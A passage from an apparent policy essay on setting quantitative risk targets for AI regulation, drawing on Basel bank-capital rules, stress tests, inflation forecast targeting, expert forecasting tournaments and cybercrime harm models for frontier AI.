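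The Basel Committee knew about this problem and set the confidence level high partly to allow for it. That was prudent, but it means one failure in a thousand years was never a forecast, and outsiders can't tell how much of the margin the errors have used up. The committee, rather than politicians, chose the figure, and describes it as the level supervisors "feel comfortable to live with". For consumer loans and mortgages, the committee "reverse engineered" the correlations, partly from large banks' own calculations of their capital. The framework also let the committee make an adjustment to keep total capital in the system roughly where it had been. This suggests that existing practice shaped the requirement at least as much as any view about how many bank failures a country should accept.

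The formula also leaves out most of Tucker's second input. It doesn't account for one bank's failure bringing down another, or for depositors rushing to withdraw their money, so it can't be used to calculate how often a crisis will happen. If 20 banks each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year and fail independently, at least one will fail about once in 50 years, which a country can handle. If they only fail together, the whole banking system will fail about once in 1,000 years.

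The crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how much the formula omitted, although it wasn't a clean test, because European banks had only just begun to use the formula and American commercial banks had not yet adopted it. When the market for securities backed by loans dried up in 2007, banks had to write down their own holdings just when other firms most needed to borrow from them. Doubts about which banks were solvent then spread through the system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports an estimate that regulators would have needed to set an extra capital buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent of British banks' risk-weighted assets in 2007 for the banks to absorb the losses without severely cutting their lending. Risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

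Regulators kept the formula after the crisis, and it was still in the international rules in August 2026 (Basel Committee's *IRB approach*). They also added a cruder limit on total borrowing that doesn't depend on the banks' own risk estimates, partly in case those estimates are wrong.

### Testing banks against a published scenario

Since the crisis, central banks have relied much more on stress tests, in which the central bank describes an imaginary disaster and works out with the banks how much each would lose. The Bank of England's 2025 scenario had the economy shrinking by 5 per cent, house prices falling by 28 per cent and Bank Rate reaching 8 per cent, according to Particle.news' *Bank of England Lowers Bank Capital Benchmark to 13% as Stability Risks*. All seven of the largest lenders passed by a wide margin, mostly because they had started with more capital than the rules required.

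Tucker calls published stress tests "nothing short of transformational". Bank supervisors had worked in secret since the nineteenth century, and he thinks secret supervision belongs under the control of politicians or a legislative committee. With published tests, outsiders can read the scenario, see each bank's result and argue about whether the test was hard enough. The authorities still keep their own models private, because banks might otherwise game them.

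A stress test covers only the shocks in its scenario and the firms on its list. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and the customers then rushed to withdraw their money. The severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test had interest rates falling. The bank wasn't in that test anyway, because it had grown so quickly that its first wasn't due until 2024. The Basel formula for loans would have helped little, because it covers the risk that borrowers don't repay, and the American government backed most of the bank's bonds.

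Credit Suisse collapsed in the same month, even though it had more capital than the rules required. Capital can absorb a bank's losses, but it can't stop depositors from leaving, and years of scandals and losses had driven Credit Suisse's customers away. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but instead arranged a state-backed takeover by the bank's rival UBS.

Blame was fairly easy to assign in the American case. The Federal Reserve's own review faulted the bank's managers and its supervisors, who had seen weaknesses but acted too slowly. It's harder to say whether regulators had made the whole system safe enough, because a single crisis can be bad luck.

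Financial crises at least recur, so regulators can use what they learn. Economists who study how much capital banks need can look at several hundred years of banking crises. Central banks can also step in during a crisis. In autumn 2022, the Bank of England briefly bought government bonds to stop a spiral of forced selling by funds that managed pension money. According to Kroszner, the Financial Policy Committee meanwhile oversaw work to make the funds more resilient, so that the Bank could stop buying.

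### A resilience standard for AI

A legislature could write a resilience standard for AI. Here is an invented example:

> If anyone steals and publishes a frontier model that can carry out cyberattacks unaided, every hospital shall restore emergency care within 12 hours, and every region shall have its electricity back within 48 hours.

The leak is the shock that hospitals, power companies and their software suppliers have to withstand. The company that built the model can do little by then, since it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Unlike in banking, where the firms that take the risks also hold the capital, a hospital would be paying to defend itself against another company's product, unless the legislature made AI companies contribute. The regulator could separately require AI companies to withstand attempted theft, which would make the leak less likely.

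As a goal in its own right, this does much better on the four tests than the sample catastrophe target. Inspectors could give hired hackers the most capable model available and let them attack a copy of a hospital's network. They could then time how long the staff took to restore the system from backups or go back to paper. A hospital that took three days would clearly have failed, and it could fix the problem and retake the test.

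It is hard to decide whether this is the right standard, because some of the inputs are much easier to obtain than others. Politicians can supply the tolerance. The 12 and 48 hours are choices about how much disruption to accept, and ministers could make them once they were told the cost.

The model of how the damage would spread is incomplete. Engineers know that hospitals need electricity and that power companies need communications. But many organisations depend on the same few software suppliers, and probably nobody has a full map of what would fail together. It's also unclear how much the same AI models would help defenders find and repair weaknesses first.

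The third input is almost entirely missing. Basel's supervisors could draw on records of company defaults from the G10 countries. There is no comparable record of stolen frontier models, and a record from two years ago would describe much weaker models anyway. Unlike recessions, attackers also choose their targets after looking at the defences. Without this input, nobody can say whether the standard would cover nearly all leaks or only the mild ones. Parliament would be buying protection against a particular event, which could easily be worth the money, but it wouldn't know how much risk was left or whether the yearly chance of a million deaths was below 1 in 10,000.

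Some shocks don't suit this approach at all. A government could require enough vaccine capacity and protective equipment to get through an engineered pandemic of a stated severity, but it's much harder to say what would have to withstand a permanent loss of control over AI systems. A central bank can lend money to a failing bank or take it over. Nothing outside humanity could rescue it in a similar way, so a regulator would have to rely on preventing the loss of control.

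### Who controls the other two inputs

As with the Dutch dikes, experts can undo the politicians' choice of risk tolerance by changing the estimates used to apply it. In the loan example, halving the estimate of defaults raised the real risk to 1 in 250, while the official tolerance stayed at 1 in 1,000.

The Bank of England has published a much larger example. In 2015 its Financial Policy Committee set a benchmark for the capital of the whole banking system at about 14 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The committee had judged that resolution would make crises rarer and less costly, and this judgement lowered the figure by about 5 percentage points, or £95 billion. In December 2025 it reaffirmed the judgement and cut the benchmark to 13 per cent, which the Bank places towards the lower end of the range likely to be best for long-run growth. The Bank successfully resolved Silicon Valley Bank's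 British arm in 2023, but that was a small bank. When Credit Suisse, a large bank, failed that year, the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of using resolution, which is a reason to doubt that governments will use it when it matters most.

Required capital can also fall without a change in the benchmark. Banks' average risk weights have dropped by 7.5 percentage points since the start of 2016, so a 14 per cent benchmark required about £60 billion less capital than it otherwise would have. The Bank says this happened because banks shifted to a less risky mix of assets, and it considers the flexibility desirable. It may be right, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the assets became safer or the banks' estimates of their risk became more favourable.

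In the experts' defence, all these figures are public, so anyone can see that £95 billion rests on a judgement about resolution and argue with it. Tucker accepts that the second and third inputs aren't purely scientific, since government policy on competition and the structure of the industry affects how shocks spread. He wants all three inputs to be as explicit as possible, and he wants the committee to reset its main requirements at fixed intervals. It would publish its reasons even when it left the requirements unchanged, so that this too would count as a decision.

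Publication helps less if the arguments mostly come from one side. Banks can pay people to argue that a requirement is too strict, while, as Tucker notes, nobody lobbies for stability. Politicians may also favour looser requirements. In November 2025, a week before the Bank published its lower benchmark, the Chancellor told the committee in a letter that Britain must "regulate for risk and for growth" (HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2025)). The analysis must have been nearly finished by then, so the letter probably didn't cause the cut, but it does show which way the government was leaning. An AI regulator could expect similar pressure from companies that know far more about their models than it does.

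The objection is strongest when politicians express their tolerance as a probability. Few members of parliament could say whether a correlation should be 0.19 or 0.30, but any of them can ask why house prices fall by 28 per cent in the scenario rather than 40. Politicians would therefore keep more control over an AI standard if they approved the shock and the required result, such as restoring electricity within 48 hours, than if they approved a confidence level. Experts would still draw up the list of shocks, and any shock they left off would go untested, as a sharp rise in interest rates did in America in 2022.

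## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

An AI regulator can't observe the probability of a catastrophe, but it can ask people to estimate it. A legislature could rewrite the sample target to require the regulator to keep an expert panel's median estimate below 1 in 10,000 a year. The regulator would then have a published figure to guide its decisions, much as central banks already use a forecast to guide theirs.

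### Steering by a forecast of inflation

A central bank can do almost nothing about this month's inflation, because earlier decisions and contracts have largely fixed it. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, therefore argued that the bank should target its own inflation forecast. In his model, interest rates take two years to affect inflation, so the bank sets today's rate to make the forecast for two years ahead equal the inflation target. If the target is 2 per cent, the forecast is 3 per cent, and each percentage point on the interest rate lowers the forecast by half a point, the bank raises the rate by two points.

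Svensson calls a central bank's inflation forecast an ideal intermediate target, meaning something the bank aims at on the way to its real goal. It is the current figure most closely correlated with future inflation, the bank can control it better than inflation itself, and the public can see it if the bank publishes it. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* says the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand all work roughly like this.

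A central bank's inflation forecast can be checked two years later, when the actual figure comes out. One missed forecast proves little, because a shock may have hit in the meantime. But if the forecasts average 2 per cent over a decade while inflation averages 3, anyone can show that the bank's model is wrong. A panel estimating the risk of AI catastrophe could not be checked this way, because the next few years would probably pass without a catastrophe whether it put the yearly risk at 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 500.

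### When forecasters predict the regulator

Svensson wanted the bank to use its own forecast. Other economists had proposed using the consensus of outside forecasters, which seems better for accountability because the bank can't adjust it. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that strictly targeting private forecasts usually leaves no rational expectations equilibrium, meaning that no set of forecasts would be consistent with the policy it led to.

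Forecasters predict the policy as well as the economy. If they trust a central bank to do whatever keeps inflation at 2 per cent, their best forecast is always 2 per cent, and the bank can no longer use it to decide whether to raise or cut rates. Bernanke and Woodford accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but conclude that the bank must ultimately rely on an explicit model of the economy.

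A panel of experts on AI would have the same difficulty. Suppose its members think the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 under present safeguards, and the law requires the regulator to tighten safeguards until the panel's estimate falls below 1 in 10,000. Members who trust the regulator to do this will report a figure below the limit straight away. The regulator then has no reason to tighten safeguards, and the risk stays at 1 in 1,000. If the members foresee this and report 1 in 1,000, the regulator will tighten safeguards and their forecast will be too high.

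A regulator could ask for a conditional forecast of the risk if safeguards stayed as they are. But if the regulator then tightens them, nobody can score the forecast. A conditional forecast can also mislead about cause and effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win the next election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, forecasters might expect more danger in years when a regulator blocks a model, simply because regulators block models that look dangerous.

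Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, is using the computer strategy game *Freeciv* to investigate whether forecasters can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This should show whether forecasters can do so in a game, but that would be only weak evidence that they can do so for AI regulation.

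### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts in subjects including AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning.

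The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000 a year. If a regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for extinction alone, the AI experts' estimate would be about four times the limit and the superforecasters' about half of it. The AI experts' own estimates also varied, with the middle half ranging from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

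Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In comments on the announcement, some participants partly blamed the format. One said that replies often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the subject. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

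People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that some of the disagreement about AI comes from differences in general outlook, which more evidence about AI would not necessarily resolve.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the institute surveyed the public separately, people who answered in odds put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, who knew more about the subject or about probability. That's plausible, but even a tenfold difference would matter to a regulator, and a law could state the same limit as "1 in 10,000" or "0.01 per cent".

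### Whether accuracy can settle it

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on them. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Across all participants, accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so a legislature couldn't use it to choose between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

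Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard by then. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extrapolating current trends.

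Forecasters have continued to make errors about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. A forecast from summer 2026 gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts as an underestimate.

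These results are a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' low estimates of risk, but not a decisive one, because a forecaster who is wrong about how fast AI improves could still be right that people will keep it under control. Taking the median of a group's forecasts also won't correct an error that most of the group shares.

### More panels and more numbers

The institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had 339 experts at launch. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

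In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

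| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100 when no scenario was specified. The difference between the forecasts for each scenario is probably more useful to a regulator than any single figure, because the regulator can monitor which scenario is coming true.

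Some LEAP forecasters thought a deadly AI catastrophe less likely because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. The median expert also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The low forecasts therefore depend partly on governments acting, and a government that did less because of them would make them less reliable.

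In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which is much closer to a monthly inflation figure. It takes the median of forecasts from four leading AI models and is updated weekly, more often than a human panel would accept. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the chance of the same kind of AI catastrophe at 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

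This statistic would be convenient, and it comes from outside the regulator. But all four models at the launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the target would be meant to restrain. The institute also picks whichever eligible models score highest on a measure of general ability, so the figure can jump when the models change even if the danger stays the same. The institute justifies trusting the models partly by citing tests in which they are about as accurate as superforecasters, but those tests use questions whose answers eventually become known.

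### The Delphi study

The highest recent figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, out of a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

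On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. Assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the experts lowered that figure to 12 per cent, but still put every risk above 5 per cent.

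"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. The death threshold matches the sample target, but the financial threshold is far lower. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five such years would total about $100 billion, although AI did not cause all of these losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The results do not show how much of the 21.5 per cent refers to deaths.

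The estimates for the 18 risks don't give an overall probability of catastrophe either. With exactly a 10 per cent chance of each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if they were independent and 10 per cent if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high total, because they didn't ask for an overall estimate and the outcomes are probably linked.

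The study states that its figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The participants were risk specialists, not proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried than other experts. The study is reasonable evidence about which risks specialists would tackle first, which was its purpose, but much weaker evidence about how likely any of those risks is.

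### A forecast with a trigger

A more practical kind of forecast deals with biological risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

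Most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' forecast was now 1.5 per cent. But an expert who learned that a model had passed the test so early might decide that it was a poor guide to real danger, and a regulator would have to ask the experts again to find out.

Experts in the study also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. The median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also made their models harder to misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The comparison may still be useful even if both figures are badly wrong, since a habit of overestimating rare events would probably raise both. A legislature could require the screening, and inspectors could check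 that it was done, without agreement on the probability.

The estimates in these studies become easier to compare as yearly rates, although this treats the risk as constant over each period.

| Study | Who estimated | Event | Central estimate | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
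| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.3% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Automated outlook, 2026 | Four AI models | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.47% | 1 in 900 |
| Delphi study, 2025 | Risk specialists | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, within five years | 21.5% | 1 in 21 |
| Biological-risk study | Experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | 1 in 330 |

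Assuming a constant rate also hides large differences between years. In the four AI models' forecasts, the chance of a catastrophe in the next 12 months is only 0.01 per cent, about a tenth of the yearly average up to 2030.

### The case against using these numbers

The best-known criticism of such estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a probability must be able to justify that probability. They don't object to forecasting as research.

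Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see three possible ways to justify a probability estimate for extinction by AI. The first is past experience with similar events, which insurers use to price car accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates small impacts to large ones. No comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

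Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is a little more hopeful about learning from smaller disasters, because people can observe them. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so data on such events may well become available. But forecasters most often expected them to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and even data from a hundred power cuts would reveal very little about engineered viruses.

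Narayanan and Kapoor question the common practice of trusting a forecaster's judgement because of a good record. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between zero and 100 per cent. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, but never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than G.

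The answer is around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error. G's probabilities are off for only one event in a hundred, and never by more than a percentage point, so luck affects the scores far more than these errors do.

The totals are this large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if the questions covered only events with a probability below 1 per cent. Researchers could therefore probably catch someone who exaggerates rare risks in general, but not from an ordinary forecasting record. They would also have to assume that skill at judging rare floods or coups carries over to AI, which is the first objection again.

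Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may add to the bias. Someone who thinks 1 in 100 and 1 in a million are equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 in 200. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1 in 10,000, which is the limit in the sample target.

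### Replies from forecasters

Forecasters reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is making a forecast, and that numbers only make the forecast clearer. "Negligible" is an estimate, but readers can take it to mean anything from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Numbers also show what would change someone's mind. If an AI-assisted cyberattack cut off a country's electricity, a sceptic might go from one in a million to one in 20,000, while a pessimist who had expected such an attack might barely move from 10 per cent.

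Proponents of these forecasts also value changes in the estimates over time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed. The invasion began on 24 February. The example is impressive, but those forecasters had relevant history to draw on and found out within weeks whether they were right. A rise in an AI panel's estimate might mean that the danger had grown or that the same alarming essay had influenced all its members.

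A reader made a different objection in a comment on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible and believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader asked how they could be confident about that if the probabilities are so uncertain, and suggested that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

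Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable value choice, but it doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts. Someone who puts more weight on avoiding irreversible harm could start from the same uncertainty and ask AI companies to prove their models safe.

Their argument is stronger against a catastrophe target than against precaution in general, because a target requires a regulator to tighten its rules when the estimated risk is above the limit and allows it to relax them when the estimate is well below. If an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is too unreliable to justify blocking a model, then an estimate of 1 in 50,000 is also too unreliable to justify releasing one.

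### Paying for an honest answer

Even if a panel has useful knowledge, its members need a reason to work hard and report what they believe, and nobody can pay them for being right about extinction. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. If the others are working hard to find the truth, a forecaster can best predict their answers by doing the same. In a trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts about as good as those from ordinary scoring.

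Scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's estimates depends on two assumptions, that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both in the case of AI. A superforecaster in a new tournament who privately put the risk at 2 per cent could look up the old median of 0.38 per cent and submit 0.4 per cent. If others did the same, the estimates would converge without anyone having learned more about the risk. In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of risk. Their accuracy shows that they understood their colleagues, but it does not show that the risk was low.

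Predictions about opinions are also easy to mistake for probabilities. In LEAP's first report, the average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would later say the rapid scenario best fitted AI progress by 2030. The report described this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

Financial markets offer another way to estimate the probability of a disaster. An investor in a catastrophe bond lends money in return for extra interest, and loses the money if a specified disaster happens. If investors cared only about their average return, extra interest of 2 per cent a year would mean that they put the yearly chance of the disaster at about 2 per cent. Unlike members of an expert panel, investors stand to lose money if their estimates are careless.

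The method works poorly for very small probabilities. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the average annual loss on £100 million is £10,000, which would barely cover a legal review of the contract. Suppose investors want at least 1 per cent extra for holding such an unusual investment. If the risk rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the extra interest would rise from about 1.01 to 1.1 per cent, and ordinary market movements could easily hide the change. Investors in these bonds also usually rely on a specialist firm's risk model, so the price partly repeats that firm's estimate.

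The bond also needs a clear trigger. The World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, paid out in April 2020 under rules that included counts of deaths. With an AI bond, someone would have to rule on whether AI had caused the disaster, with £100 million depending on the answer. An AI company could also buy the bonds at a low rate of interest to make the risk look small, which might cost it less than the safeguards. The bond's price also can't reflect the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

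### Writing a panel into the law

A law that capped a panel's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would be easy to state, and anyone could check whether the panel had reported a higher figure. But the figure would measure only the panel's opinion of the risk. The regulator could respond to a rise within weeks, though the rise might reflect a change in the panel's mood. A disaster could also follow years in which the regulator had met its target.

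Someone would also have to choose the members, and with the 2022 forecasters that choice alone would have decided whether the regulator met its limit. A minister who found the limit too strict could lower the estimate by appointing a few more superforecasters with excellent records.

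## Risk models that put numbers on AI harm

A risk model breaks a disaster into steps, gives each step a number and combines the numbers, as nuclear engineers do with fault trees and event trees. This lets outsiders see which step they disagree with, which they can't do when a forecasting panel gives one figure for the whole chance of a disaster. Several groups have tried this for AI since 2025. They have made the most progress on cybercrime, which has more data than most other AI risks.

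### From a test score to expected harm

Most risk models for the misuse of AI rest on one formula. For each pathway, meaning one kind of attacker doing one kind of damage,

expected harm per year = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from each success. Analysts do the calculation with AI and again without it, subtract, and add up the differences across all the pathways:

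added harm = Σ (N<sub>AI</sub> × P<sub>AI</sub> × H<sub>AI</sub> − N<sub>0</sub> × P<sub>0</sub> × H<sub>0</sub>)

Here is an example with invented round numbers.

| Pathway | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fraud | 1,000 × 10% × $1 million = $100 million | 1,500 × 20% × $1 million = $300 million | $200 million |
| Rare attack on a power grid | 2 × 1% × $10 billion = $200 million | 2 × 1.5% × $10 billion = $300 million | $100 million |

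In the example, AI adds $300 million of fraud a year in total. Test results usually enter the calculation through P. Suppose the AI model completes 40 per cent of the tasks in a test of relevant skills. Somebody then has to judge how often criminals who use it will succeed. The $300 million figure assumes that their success rate rises from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. With the same test score but an estimate of 12 per cent, AI would add only $80 million.

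A catastrophe target would limit the probability of a disaster, and expected harm can fall while that probability rises. The fraud succeeds hundreds of times a year and no single case is a disaster, while the annual chance of a $10 billion attack rises from about 2 to about 3 per cent. Suppose better fraud prevention then saves $150 million a year, but the chance of the attack rises again, to about 4 per cent, which adds about $100 million to expected harm. The total falls by about $50 million even though a disaster has become more likely. A legislature that cares mainly about disasters would have to ask for a separate estimate of the probability of very large losses.

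### A $500 billion starting point

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to cybercrime in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted a minimum danger threshold that every frontier company could share, because the companies' own thresholds differ too much to compare. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

The cybercrime risk models start from an estimate of the damage cybercrime would do each year without AI, which is about $500 billion, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from a 2026 study by Kamile Lukosiute and two colleagues, who scaled up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals and used world spending on cybersecurity as a third source. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which is best treated as a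 lower bound.

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, and say so. They divided the $500 billion among ten pathways, choosing the number of attempts, success rates and losses to match that total. They then chose how many extra attempts AI would cause (between 2 and 20 per cent more, depending on the pathway) and the success rates for most of those attempts. They calculate that AI would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use Mythos Preview online. About 73 per cent of that comes from common crimes that need little skill.

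In this risk model's test, an AI model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without help. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Earlier models never completed it. The paper uses these results directly as the success rate for skilled groups attacking large companies.

| Complete attacks in the test | Estimated added harm per year |
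|---|---|
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| None | $49.9 billion |

Nearly three quarters of the estimate therefore does not depend on the test score. An AI model that failed the test every time would still appear to add almost $50 billion of harm a year, because the assumptions about common crime stay the same. The dollar figure now barely distinguishes a dangerous AI model from a much weaker one, though a better test of how much AI helps ordinary criminals could fix this.

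The paper contains a second estimate of the success rate for skilled attacks. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of the 60 per cent from the test. Anterola and colleagues report the gap as an open question and keep the 60 per cent. Using 8.4 per cent would cut the contribution from skilled attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

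The estimate depends even more on who benefits from AI. The calculation applies the improved success rates only to the extra attempts that AI causes. If existing criminals also used AI and reached the same rates in all but the most sophisticated attacks, the paper's own inputs would give about $164 billion. The headline estimate also leaves out defenders' use of AI. The total would be $43.1 billion if defenders' AI prevented half of the added low-skill crime, and $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it.

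### Comparing the estimate with a limit

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a limit of $1 billion a year, which they take from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The comparison is loose because the law's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from crimes far too small to meet that threshold. They acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as an order of magnitude.

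They then ask how much the harm would fall if fewer people could use the AI model. The next table gives the added harm, in billions of dollars a year, for the low, central and high estimates of cybercrime without AI.

| Who can use the AI model | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone can use it online | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
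| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The company's own staff only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

To get below $1 billion at the central baseline, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under open online access. Vetting customers appears to achieve this comfortably, but only because the authors assumed it would keep out nearly all low-skilled criminals and most skilled ones. If those guesses are a little more than three times too optimistic, vetted access also exceeds $1 billion. The authors therefore treat the 1.5 per cent as something for auditors to check, and make a strong claim only about open online access, which exceeds $1 billion at every baseline.

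That claim is robust, because it would fail only if the central estimate were 68 times too high. But it holds equally well for an AI model that scored zero on the test, so it can't help a regulator decide which AI models to restrict.

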